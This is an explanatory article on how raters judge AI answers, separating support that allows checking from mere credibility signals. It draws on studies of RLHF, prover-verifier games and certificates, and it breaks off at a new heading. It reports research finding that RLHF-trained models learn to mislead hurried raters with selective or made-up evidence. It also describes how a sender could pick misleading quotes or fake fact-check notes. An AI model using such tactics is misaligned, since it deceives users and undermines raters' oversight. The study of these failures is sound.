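# Evidence that enables checking and evidence that signals credibility

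## Judging an answer by the support that comes with it

Evidence can help a reader check whether a statement is true, as a page number does when the reader has the book. It can also make a statement more believable without helping the reader check it, as a mention of unnamed experts usually does. People who judge testimony, scientific papers or news have always had to distinguish the two. This has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence (AI) because AI models now answer factual questions for hundreds of millions of people. Their answers often come with quotes, links, figures and explanations, and someone has to judge whether the answers are right.

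### Who rates AI answers, and why

A *rater* is the person or AI model that judges whether an answer is correct. Many raters are contractors. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of people to read real users' conversations with ChatGPT. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, confirmed that it also uses human review. Google does not publish its numbers, but The Nation (2025) printed an estimate of as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contracting firms.

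AI models do a growing share of this rating. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe language models as filling a pivotal role in research that people used to fill. Ordinary users are raters too, because they must decide whether to act on what they read. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that most verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. People they interviewed complained about the effort.

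Companies use ratings to measure their models, for instance by counting how often raters prefer one model's answers to another's. They also use ratings to train models, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then show people several answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The procedure doesn't require the preferred answer to be true. As Lambert notes, raters only have to prefer it to the other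 answers they see, and all of the answers may be wrong.

If raters tend to approve wrong answers that come with convincing arguments, training on their ratings will push the model toward convincing arguments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Raters saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice and argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In one version of the experiment, they accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. Overall approval rose, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Some of the trained model's arguments used selectively chosen or made-up evidence. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages probably do not carry over to current ones, but the same incentive exists wherever hurried raters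 supply the reward.

Raters often can't tell whether an answer is true, partly because they have little time. In 2023, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarized a Bloomberg investigation into the people who rated Google's chatbot Bard. They sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, and under their guidelines they were to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, with no need for "a rigorous fact check". One training example involved assessing dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. For a rough comparison, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited 475 people online to check single sentences written by Google's Gemini. Participants checked about 25 an hour, or a little under two and a half minutes each, and their verdicts matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time.

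More time would not always help. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers the possibility that answers will be too technical, or span too many fields, for any one person to verify. Groups of experts with no time limit can get closer to the truth on many questions, but Wen and colleagues point out that they cost too much for large-scale training or evaluation. A rater who can't verify an answer relies on whatever support comes with it.

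### The drug D example

The drug and the trial in this example are invented. A user asks an AI model whether drug D helps against migraine, and the model answers that a trial found the drug cut migraine days from 8 to 5 a month. The statement about the trial is the *claim*, which a rater has to judge true or false. The AI model is the *sender*, since it makes the claim and chooses what to put next to it. Anything it puts there to make the claim believable is *support*. The rater is a contractor with a web browser, no medical training and three minutes. The rater's *checking budget* is the time, effort, money and access to documents available for this judgment, and here the three minutes are most of it.

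Suppose the model supports its answer with an exact quote, "Mean monthly migraine days fell from 8 to 5 in the drug D group". It gives the location as page 6 of the trial report and links to a free copy. The rater can open the report and search for the sentence to see whether it is there, which takes perhaps a minute.

The rater would do well to spend the remaining two minutes reading the lines around the sentence. *Erenumab for Migraine Prevention in a 1-Year Compassionate Use Program* summarises STRIVE, a trial of a real migraine-prevention drug, erenumab. The trial's 955 adults began with about 8 migraine days a month. By the later months of the trial, those on the 70 mg dose had 3.2 fewer and those on placebo had 1.8 fewer. "From 8 to 5" would describe the treated group fairly well but would leave out that the drop on placebo was more than half as large. The word "cut" in the claim about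 drug D implies that the drug caused the whole fall. A genuine quote can therefore accompany a false or misleading claim, as Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) found in *GopherCite* with a model they had trained to quote its sources. But a rater who has page 6 open can at least look for the placebo group.

Now suppose the model offers no quote and writes that leading neurologists agree. The rater has no source to open, because the model doesn't name the neurologists or say when or where they gave their opinions. The rater could spend the three minutes searching for what neurologists think of drug D, but the model's claim wouldn't make that research any faster.

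Chatbot answers often invoke an authority without giving a link in the text. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, give the example of an assistant that invokes an agency's "official notice" about a deadline without linking to it. They examined 368,644 saved chatbot answers that contained something checkable and that a user had replied to. Of these, 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority, and 1.33% contained a written web address. Users probably saw a smaller gap on screen, because saved chats can lose the source panels that a chatbot displays beside its text.

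Twelve citations look much better than anonymous neurologists because a rater can open each one, but three minutes allows only fifteen seconds per paper. That is enough time to confirm that one or two of the papers exist, which is a useful check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin recall, attorneys submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up, and a federal court sanctioned them. But a paper can exist, and even be about migraine, without mentioning drug D. Finding which of the twelve reports the trial, and where it gives the figures, would probably take several times the three minutes available. If the model had pointed to the one paper and the page, the rater could have run the same quick check as with the quote. The other eleven papers would have added nothing to that check, and their main effect in three minutes is to make the answer look well researched.

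The model could also give its figures to two decimal places, such as a fall in migraine days from 8.13 to 5.04. These figures look copied from a table. A rater who has the table can check them more strictly than rounded ones, because an invented 8.13 is unlikely to match by luck. Without the table, the rater cannot check 8.13 any better than 8, and the model can easily add the extra digits.

That leaves a polished explanation. Drug D, the model writes, blocks a molecule that carries pain signals, the effect builds up over several weeks, and attacks become rarer as a result. The rater can read this in well under a minute and look for contradictions, and a careful reader sometimes finds one. If there is none, the rater has learnt that drug D could plausibly work. The claim, however, concerns what happened in a particular trial. Drugs with a sensible mechanism fail in trials all the time, and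 the model could have written an equally smooth paragraph about any of them. (With a claim in arithmetic the explanation would count for more, since the reasoning itself can show that the answer is right.)

The value of a piece of support depends on whether the particular rater can, in the time available, use it for a test that would turn out differently if the claim were false. Support that allows such a test is *checkable support*. The quote on page 6 is checkable for a rater who can open the trial report, at least for what the trial recorded. A feature that raises the rater's confidence without the rater testing anything is a *credibility signal*. The agreeing neurologists are a credibility signal. For a contractor with three minutes, the number of citations, the bare decimals and the smoothness of the explanation are too.

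Neither label implies anything about the sender's honesty. A model may well write that neurologists agree because they do agree. An item's label can also change with the rater's access and time. If the trial report were behind a paywall, this rater couldn't check the quote, and its precise wording and page number would serve only as credibility signals. With a free afternoon and a library login, the same rater may be able to check the twelve citations.

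### Cheap support and scarce checking time

Credibility signals used to take effort to produce, which helped raters tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. According to *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), articulate prose usually took education and editorial labour before generative AI, so polish was an imperfect sign of competence. With AI, polished prose now takes almost no effort. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, makes a parallel argument about scientific papers. The labour of writing a plausible paper once kept out some of the unreliable ones, and AI has weakened that filter without making verification easier to a similar degree. The author writes the paper only once, but each reader must repeat the work of verifying it, from finding the central claims to judging the methods.

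For drug D, the model can generate the mention of neurologists, the references, the decimals and the explanation in seconds. It could do the same for a claim that the figure fell from 8 to 3, but it cannot add a sentence to page 6 of a report that someone else has published.

Human checking time has stayed expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgment costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that an AI model's judgment costs less than one cent. The cost of human labour stays roughly constant, while AI models keep getting better at the task and cheaper to run.

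This complicates Ma's argument, because some checking now takes much less human time. The AI rater that Jain and colleagues built was right about 87.7% of sentences, while their human raters averaged 75.1% on the same sentences. It reached that figure by splitting each sentence into separate claims, searching the web and selecting quotes to check the claims against. An AI rater that is given only the answer has to rely on the wording, which includes credibility signals, and on whatever it retains from training. People also remained better judges of the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the AI rater's confidence was lowest. It was right about 60.5% of these, while the majority verdict of the human raters was right about 71.3%. The hard cases therefore still need human raters, whose time is scarce.

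Those people may not take the time to check, either. Schwartz (2026) relays a 404 Media report in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that multiple contractors who worked on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

Many answers probably never reach a paid rater. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users, according to Cox, and each of them decides how much to check an answer. In the chats Biswas and Lin studied, 28.7% of users' replies to a checkable answer asked for its grounds or disputed it. In the rest, the user carried on, though some may have followed a link or searched elsewhere, which the transcripts do not record. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a high confidence label to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, and saw no need to check it again.

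## What makes support checkable: a definition and a test

A sender with a false claim about drug D would offer whatever makes the claim look best, not the quote from page 6. A useful test has to catch the false claim anyway.

### Tests that hold up against the sender's best support

Theorists of computation face this problem when they ask how someone can check a proof from an untrusted source. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applies their answer to language models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, judges whether each solution is correct. The verifier's test is *complete* if it accepts the prover's correct solutions. It is *sound* if it rejects every incorrect solution, including those that a model as capable as the prover writes to fool it. Neither people nor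 neural networks meet both standards perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and resists a limited set of attacks.

They also required a checkable prover to get every answer right. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) dropped that requirement, because a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for others. A model can also be right in a way nobody can check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to reach the right answer, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately than those the model wrote before this training.

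Completeness and soundness, in this relaxed form, make the definition of checkable support stricter. A particular rater, with a particular checking budget, must be able to afford a test that

- true claims usually pass, and
- false claims usually fail, even when the sender picks the best support available for the false claim.

Anything that raises the rater's confidence without such a test remains a credibility signal.

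Suppose the trial of drug D found that migraine days fell from 8 to 7, but the sender claims they fell from 8 to 5. If the sender invents a quote, the rater can expose it by searching the report. But the sender could instead quote a real sentence about a small subgroup whose figure did fall to 5, or link to a web page that it controls. A rater who only looks for the quoted words at the linked address would miss both deceptions. A rater who finds the report on the journal's own site and reads the lines around the quote would catch both, probably still within three minutes. A rater can therefore test the same quote weakly or strongly, and the quote counts as checkable if the rater has time for the strong test.

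"Usually" has no natural cut-off, because support can be more or less checkable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) places explanations on a spectrum and illustrates it with mazes. Suppose an AI model states that a maze has a way through and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can quickly trace the one drawn. The path is a certificate, because tracing it settles the matter even if nobody trusts the model. Drawing only 90% of the path would still save the person most of the work. If the question is instead which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit hardly helps, because the person still has to find the other two routes. The shortest paths to all three would help a great deal. Fok and Weld offer these variations as conjectures, but they follow from counting the work left to the person.

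A single link can be both checkable support and a credibility signal. One rater may feel more confident on seeing a medical journal's address and then open the link to check the figures, while another may stop at the address. The link lets a reader check what the trial recorded, but it gives them no practical way to check the claim that drug D is the best migraine drug on the market.

### How far a test result should move a rater

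Probability theory puts a number on the difference between a good test and a poor one. The number is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* uses this ratio as the measure of how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Bayes's theorem then gives the new belief. In the form that Crupi and colleagues (2009) set out, it reads:

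odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A rater who starts out 60% confident has odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5.

Suppose the rater starts with a 0.6 probability that a claim is true and has a test that 95% of true claims and 10% of false claims pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, so it raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.5 × 9.5 = 14.25, a probability of about 0.93. Only 5% of true claims fail, against 90% of false ones, so a failure should lower the probability from 0.6 to about 0.08.

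Now suppose the rater reads a fluent explanation, and that 90% of true claims and 80% of false claims come with an equally fluent explanation. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125, which raises the odds from 1.5 to about 1.69 and the probability from 0.6 to 0.63. The rater may well feel 90% sure, but reaching 0.9 would take a ratio of 6.

The sender's freedom to choose the support affects the lower figure in each ratio, which is how often false claims pass. If senders of false claims learn to get past the good test 60% of the time, its ratio falls from 9.5 to about 1.6, and a pass justifies a belief of only 0.70, even though the test itself hasn't changed. A rater rarely knows these percentages but can often tell roughly whether a false claim could have come with the same support.

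### Relevance, persuasiveness, confidence and faithfulness

Relevance is one of several other good qualities of support that are easy to mistake for checkability. Fok and Weld compare two answers that an AI model explains by highlighting words in a text. In one, the model says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that gives his birthplace. A rater can check this answer from the highlighted words alone. In the other, the model says a film review is positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise is relevant, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The rater has to read the rest of the review to find that out, as they would have done without the highlights.

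In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves. The problems came with an AI model's answers, half of them wrong. Five groups of 25 each saw a different kind of support, and participants decided whether each answer was correct. Persuasiveness can be treated as a test that an answer passes when a participant accepts it. The acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers then give a likelihood ratio for each kind of support.

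| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

The explanation arguing for the answer led people to accept more right answers and somewhat more wrong ones, but their acceptance was still weak evidence that an answer was right. Someone who thought the answer had a 0.6 probability of being right should raise that only to about 0.66 after learning that one of these participants had accepted it. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces, too, raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't support this, since people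 who read the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no support. Each rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so the ranking of the lower four rows could easily change in a larger study, but all five ratios are far from 9.5.

An AI model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true, and likewise for other confidence levels. Calibrated confidence would help a rater decide which claims to spend time on, but it wouldn't help the rater tell which of the claims labeled "70%" are true.

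An explanation is faithful if it shows how the model actually reached its answer. Developers need faithful explanations when they debug a model, but Fok and Weld argue that a rater judging a single answer can often do without them. A person may guess an answer by intuition and then write a careful proof, which anyone can check even though it misrepresents how the person reached the answer. The numerical weights of a large linear model are a perfectly faithful account, but no rater could use them to verify an answer. People are also poor judges of faithfulness. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants rated 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5% of the actual reasoning traces, even though a separate model had written the explanations afterwards.

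### Measuring whether justifications help

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) developed a score for *error verifiability* that they could compute for many models. Error verifiability is the degree to which a justification, meaning the reasoning or explanation that the user sees, enables a rater to tell whether the answer is right.

The score needs two judgments of each answer. In the answer-only setting, the rater sees the question and the final answer. In the answer-plus-justification setting, the rater sees the justification as well. The answer-only verdicts sort the answers into four cells:

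- wrong answers that the rater accepted
- wrong answers that the rater rejected
- right answers that the rater rejected
- right answers that the rater accepted

For each of the four cells, Zhu and colleagues calculate how often the rater's verdict is correct when the justification is provided. The balanced score is the unweighted average of these four rates.

Equal weights stop a rater from scoring well by trusting a good model. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but never catches an error. On the balanced score, that rater gets 1 in both cells of right answers and 0 in both cells of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5, no better than flipping a coin. Splitting the answers by the answer-only verdict limits the credit a justification gets for accompanying answers that are easy to judge without help, because with equal weights,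 the cases the rater misjudged unaided count for half the score.

Zhu and colleagues ran a small study with people to see whether AI models could do the rating. Nineteen university students each judged 16 answers to competition-style maths problems, eight with a justification and eight without. They had about three minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper, a calculator or a search engine. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The gap is about four judgments out of roughly 150 in each setting, too small to be evidence that justifications do harm. The result suggests that justifications added little for these students, who were already good at the task and had to pass a test in judging AI solutions before taking part.

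Three small AI models judged the same 40 answers. When they had to reply immediately, they were right 55.0% of the time from the answer alone and 84.8% of the time with the justification. When they could first write out brief reasoning, they were right 85.0% of the time from the answer alone, which was much closer to the students. Zhu and colleagues let the AI raters reason only when they saw the answer alone, because this combination agreed best with people.

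#### Training and scale

With these raters, Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. On grade-school maths, Tulu's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 88.2%. Its balanced score rose from 0.737 to 0.854 after the model learned to imitate example answers, fell to 0.823 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and ended at 0.839. The drop came from wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training makes all justifications more fluent and so removes cues to the errors, which would fit what Wen and colleagues saw with RLHF.

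The paper concludes that post-training doesn't consistently improve verifiability, but its full results look somewhat better. The score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from the raw to the finished version of both models on all four benchmarks. Most of the gain came from raters getting better at confirming right answers. For wrong answers that raters had already caught from the answer alone, the share they still caught after reading the justification fell from the raw to the finished model in all eight comparisons. This could be because the justifications became more fluent, or because the finished models made fewer easy mistakes, leaving errors that are hard to spot in any wording. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

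Zhu and colleagues also compared seven finished models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. The evidence is strongest on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. OLMo 2 got 56.3% of these right and scored 0.654, while Grok-4 got 71.6% right and scored 0.539. The AI raters at first rejected some of Grok-4's wrong answers, but after reading its justifications, they still rejected only about a fifth of those. Some of that drop may have occurred because the raters could no longer reason, but the smaller models' scores fell much less under the same rules.

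The maths results are less reliable. On MATH500, the competition-level benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 made about three mistakes in 200 questions and Qwen3 about four, and those few mistakes determine half of each model's verifiability score. Llama 4 Maverick got 90.3% right and had the highest verifiability score of all seven models. Accuracy clearly doesn't ensure verifiability, but whether it reduces verifiability is less certain. None of the seven models is close to today's best.

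#### Which rewrites helped

The same study also rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, a more professional style and simpler language all lowered the score on grade-school maths for each of three models, and had small, mixed effects on MATH500. Making the wording less certain where the model was less confident raised the score very little, typically by under 0.02, and hedging every justification worked about as well. The models' confidence was mostly a poor guide to which of their answers were wrong.

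Two rewriting methods that brought in new information did better. In *reflect-and-rephrase*, a model compares the answer with several alternative answers to the same question and rewrites the justification to show where they disagree. This raised the score on both maths benchmarks for all three models, by 0.02 to 0.08, but did not reliably help with factual questions. Zhu and colleagues think the results differ because calculations can contradict one another and so expose an error, while each factual statement needs its own outside check. In *oracle-rephrase*, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks every statement in the justification, and the rewrite includes a visible note wherever the check found a problem. This raised the score on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09.

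The notes work even though a rater who reads that a statement is incorrect has not tested it. By the definition above, such a note is a credibility signal, and it helps because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is usually right. The balanced score rises with any support that helps raters tell true statements from false ones, whether they check something or defer to a reliable source. The score is also weak evidence about soundness, because nobody in the study wrote a justification to deceive the raters. It reflects how they cope with ordinary mistakes. A sender who picked the best support for a false claim could presumably mislead raters more, for instance by adding a note that the claim had passed a fact-check.

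### AI raters in place of people

Nearly all of these results depend on AI raters behaving as people would. The AI raters and the students agreed moderately on 40 maths answers, reaching about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No person rated the factual questions, and the AI raters had no source to open when rating them.

The rules also let the AI raters reason only when they saw no justification, so the results mix the effect of the justification with the effect of reasoning. When the raters could reason in both settings, seeing the justification raised their accuracy from 85.0% to 90.8% on the answers from the student study. The definition predicts that the chance to reason would matter, because a rater who must reply at once has almost no checking budget. Some of the justifications that scored badly may have been checkable for a rater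 with a little more time.

One AI rater is also not a good substitute for another. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares how three much stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether other models' work met a list of requirements. On research tasks, the cases they got wrong overlapped by only 16.1% on average. One common error was to treat fragmentary evidence as enough to show that the work met the whole requirement.

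People may also benefit from changes that don't help an AI model. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 undergraduates look for errors in solutions to grade-school maths problems. Some read ordinary text. Others got the same reasoning in an interactive format, either as steps to click through, lines of simple code or a diagram, with colour-coded quantities and a summary of the problem alongside. Accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the interactive formats. Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, and we can't learn much from the study about how well people confirm correct solutions. But the students also had to identify the faulty step, and rejecting every solution would not have helped them do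 that. They found it 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram. The diagram added no evidence but probably made each step easier to check, which would help an AI rater less if it never loses its place in a paragraph.

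## Certificates: support that a short check can settle

Suppose an AI model's answer is that 8051 is composite, meaning it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A rater with pencil and paper could divide 8051 by each prime in turn, and would find that the first 22 do not divide it before reaching 83. If the answer also includes the equation 8051 = 83 × 97, the rater can check it with one multiplication. The equation is a certificate, as is a path drawn through a maze.

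The multiplication test is complete because every composite number has a pair of factors above 1, so a sender with a true claim can always offer a pair that passes. It is also sound, since no two whole numbers above 1 multiply to a prime and a sender with a false claim therefore has no valid pair to offer. The rater must also check that both factors are above 1, because 1 × 8051 equals 8051 too. Only an arithmetic error by the rater could let a false claim pass. If that happens once in a thousand attempts, a pass has a likelihood ratio of nearly 1,000 and should raise a rater's confidence from 60% to about 99.9%.

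A test that requires less work can still be complete but no longer sound. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is really 127. A rater who works out only the last digit knows that the answer must end in 7, and so can reject 138 but not 137. Every correct answer passes this test, but so does any wrong answer that ends in 7, and a sender who knows the test can pick one of those.

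The multiplication is also a one-sided check, since it can confirm that a number is composite but cannot show that it is prime. A rater who finds that 83 × 96 is not 8051 has learnt only that the model supplied a bad certificate. The number may still be composite, as 8051 is.

### Proving "yes" and proving "no"

For some questions, a sender can certify either answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of colouring a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The question is whether someone could colour every point red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. Such a colouring proves that the answer is yes, and the rater can check it by looking at each line once. An odd cycle, which is a closed loop through an odd number of points, such as a triangle, proves that the answer is no. The colours would have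 to alternate around the loop, so the last point would be the same colour as the first, and a line joins those two.

To check an odd cycle, a rater only has to understand why the test is sound, which is that a graph containing an odd cycle can't have a two-colouring. The rater doesn't need to know the much harder theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. That theorem makes the test complete, because it guarantees that a truthful sender will have a certificate to offer. As McConnell and colleagues point out, people who understand only why a test is sound can use answers from programs whose workings are far beyond their understanding.

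With three colours instead of two, a "no" becomes much harder to certify. If three colours are enough, a colouring still proves it, and checking it still takes one look at each line. If they are not enough, nobody knows a type of certificate that would be short for every such graph. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates like this. More exactly, every "yes" must have a certificate that passes the test (completeness), no certificate may pass when the answer is "no" (soundness), and the time the test takes may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The definition does not require certificates for "no" answers.

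Finding a certificate can take much longer than checking it. The known methods for three-colouring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the graph. But a check that counts as fast in this theory may still take far too long for a person, since a fixed power of a large number can be enormous. Conversely, some problems that a computer solves easily, such as mazes, are useful cases for a human rater.

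### Programs that output a certificate with every answer

An ordinary program for the two-colour question outputs yes or no, and the user has to trust it. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm *certifying* if it also outputs a certificate (they call it a witness) that the user or a simple program can check. Their two-colour algorithm colours a starting point red, gives its neighbours the other colour and works outward, recording which point gave each new point its colour. It then checks every line. If no line joins two points of the same colour, it outputs the colouring. If one does, it follows its records from both ends of that line back to the starting point. The two routes and the line form a closed loop of odd length.

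A certificate can even show that no better answer exists. For example, 21 is the largest whole number that divides both 252 and 105. Two divisions show that 21 divides both numbers, and the equation 5 × 105 − 2 × 252 = 21 rules out a larger one. Any number that divides both 105 and 252 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. Euclid's method for finding the answer also produces such an equation with a little extra bookkeeping.

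Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, two of the paper's authors, came to this approach because of a bug. Their software library, LEDA, included a program that tested whether a graph was planar, meaning that it could be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had reported as non-planar, together with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. The drawing was a certificate that the program was wrong, and they needed some days to find the mistake in the code. McConnell and colleagues observe that users had accepted the program's negative answers partly because it used a method known to be correct. The method was correct, but its reputation was only a credibility signal for any particular answer. Mehlhorn and Näher then made the program point to a small non-planar pattern inside any graph that it reported as non-planar. Their first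 version was much slower than the old program, and they took some time to develop one that was equally fast.

### Which explanations improve decisions

Fok and Weld argue that AI explanations help people decide in much the same way that certificates do, and hardly ever in any other way. They study people who make decisions with advice from an AI model, and ask when the person and the model together do better than either would alone. Their argument goes roughly like this:

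1. The pair can beat the AI model only if the person overrules it when it is wrong and mostly leaves its right answers alone.
2. To do that, the person has to find out whether the particular answer is right.
3. This has to cost less than solving the problem unaided, or the advice has saved nothing.
4. An explanation therefore improves the decision only if it makes the answer cheap enough to verify.
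5. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which doesn't make the answer easier to verify.

In their example, which uses invented numbers, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI model is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise exactly which answers are right. Both accept those answers and solve the other cases themselves, so Avery scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. This assumes that the images the model gets right are no easier for people than the rest. Even a model that is usually wrong can therefore help if its correct answers come with certificates.

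Fok and Weld also surveyed earlier experiments and sorted 29 combinations of task and explanation.

| Could people verify answers from the explanation? | Did the person and the AI model together beat each alone? | Number | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia |
| No | No | 21 | Predicting reoffending, income or apartment prices; treating sepsis |
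| No | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation | 3 | Judging the tone of reviews, logic questions, classifying images |

Every explanation in the survey that allowed verification helped. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, in experiments whose results were already public. Some of their judgments are debatable. For example, they count a written rationale as verifiable for trivia but not for logic questions, although a reader can often check a logical argument step by step. The five successes also involved questions with a definite answer that a person could recognise, whereas many of the failures involved predicting what would happen to someone. No explanation can let a judge verify whether a defendant will reoffend next year. Fok and Weld acknowledge this, but it means we can't tell from the survey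 whether explanations failed because they were poor or because the task allowed no check.

Fok and Weld's conclusion is too strong if it means that only verification can help. Zhu and colleagues added fact-check notes to justifications, and the notes helped raters who verified nothing themselves. Fok and Weld partly allow for this, since they accept that a person may sensibly defer to an AI model with a better record.

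#### Partial and one-sided verification

Suppose a sender claims that a maze has a path to the exit but draws only 90% of it. The test is still sound if the person checking accepts the claim only after finding the rest of the path. Someone who sees the line end close to the exit and assumes the rest has tested very little, because a sender with a false claim could draw a line that ends just as close but is blocked by a wall.

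A complete path can certify only that the maze has a way through. If the path crosses a wall, that path fails, but another may exist. To prove that there is no way through, the sender could trace an unbroken line of wall that separates the entrance from the exit, just as an odd cycle proves that a graph can't be two-colored. Fok and Weld's film review example has no such certificate for either answer.

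Some explanations seem to help by exposing a fatal flaw. Fok and Weld mention an AI model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. This gives a doctor good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but does not make it easier to verify. Fok and Weld argue that such flaws are rare, because AI models often go wrong for plausible reasons. They add that the diagnosis may be right even if the reason is wrong, so the doctor has to start again and saves no time.

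The first reply is convincing for a single diagnosis. Suppose that 2% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones come with a visible flaw. A doctor who is 60% confident in a diagnosis should drop to about 13% after seeing a flaw, but rise only to about 65% after finding none. The second reply is less convincing for a doctor who has a hundred diagnoses to review and time to redo ten, because knowing which ten to redo would be very useful.

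Checking an answer also doesn't help if the rater ignores the result. Kawada and Kellis had twelve language models judge proposed answers and, in separate trials, solve the same problems while seeing the proposed answer. On one set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when judging it still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when solving the problem. An AI rater may therefore be able to check an answer correctly and still give a verdict that doesn't depend on the check.

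#### Laughlin's four conditions

Psychologists had studied a similar property in groups of people long before AI models gave advice. Fok and Weld draw on the work of Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos, who held that a person can demonstrate an answer to a group when four conditions hold:

- The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics for the problem.
- There is enough information to reach a solution within that system.
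- Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
- The member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to show it to the others.

A Sudoku puzzle usually meets all four conditions. The question of who deserves a loan may fail the first, because people can disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that a group needed only one correct member to solve a mathematical problem whose answer could be demonstrated.

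For an AI answer, the model takes the place of the member with the solution and the rater that of everyone else. The factorisation of 8051 meets the conditions for any rater who can multiply, while the drug D quote meets them only for a rater who can open the report and understands what a placebo group is for. But the conditions are mainly about completeness. They describe when a person with the right answer can convince the group, but not whether a person with a wrong answer could do the same. A rater also needs soundness when the sender has something to gain from approval.

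### Machine-checked proofs

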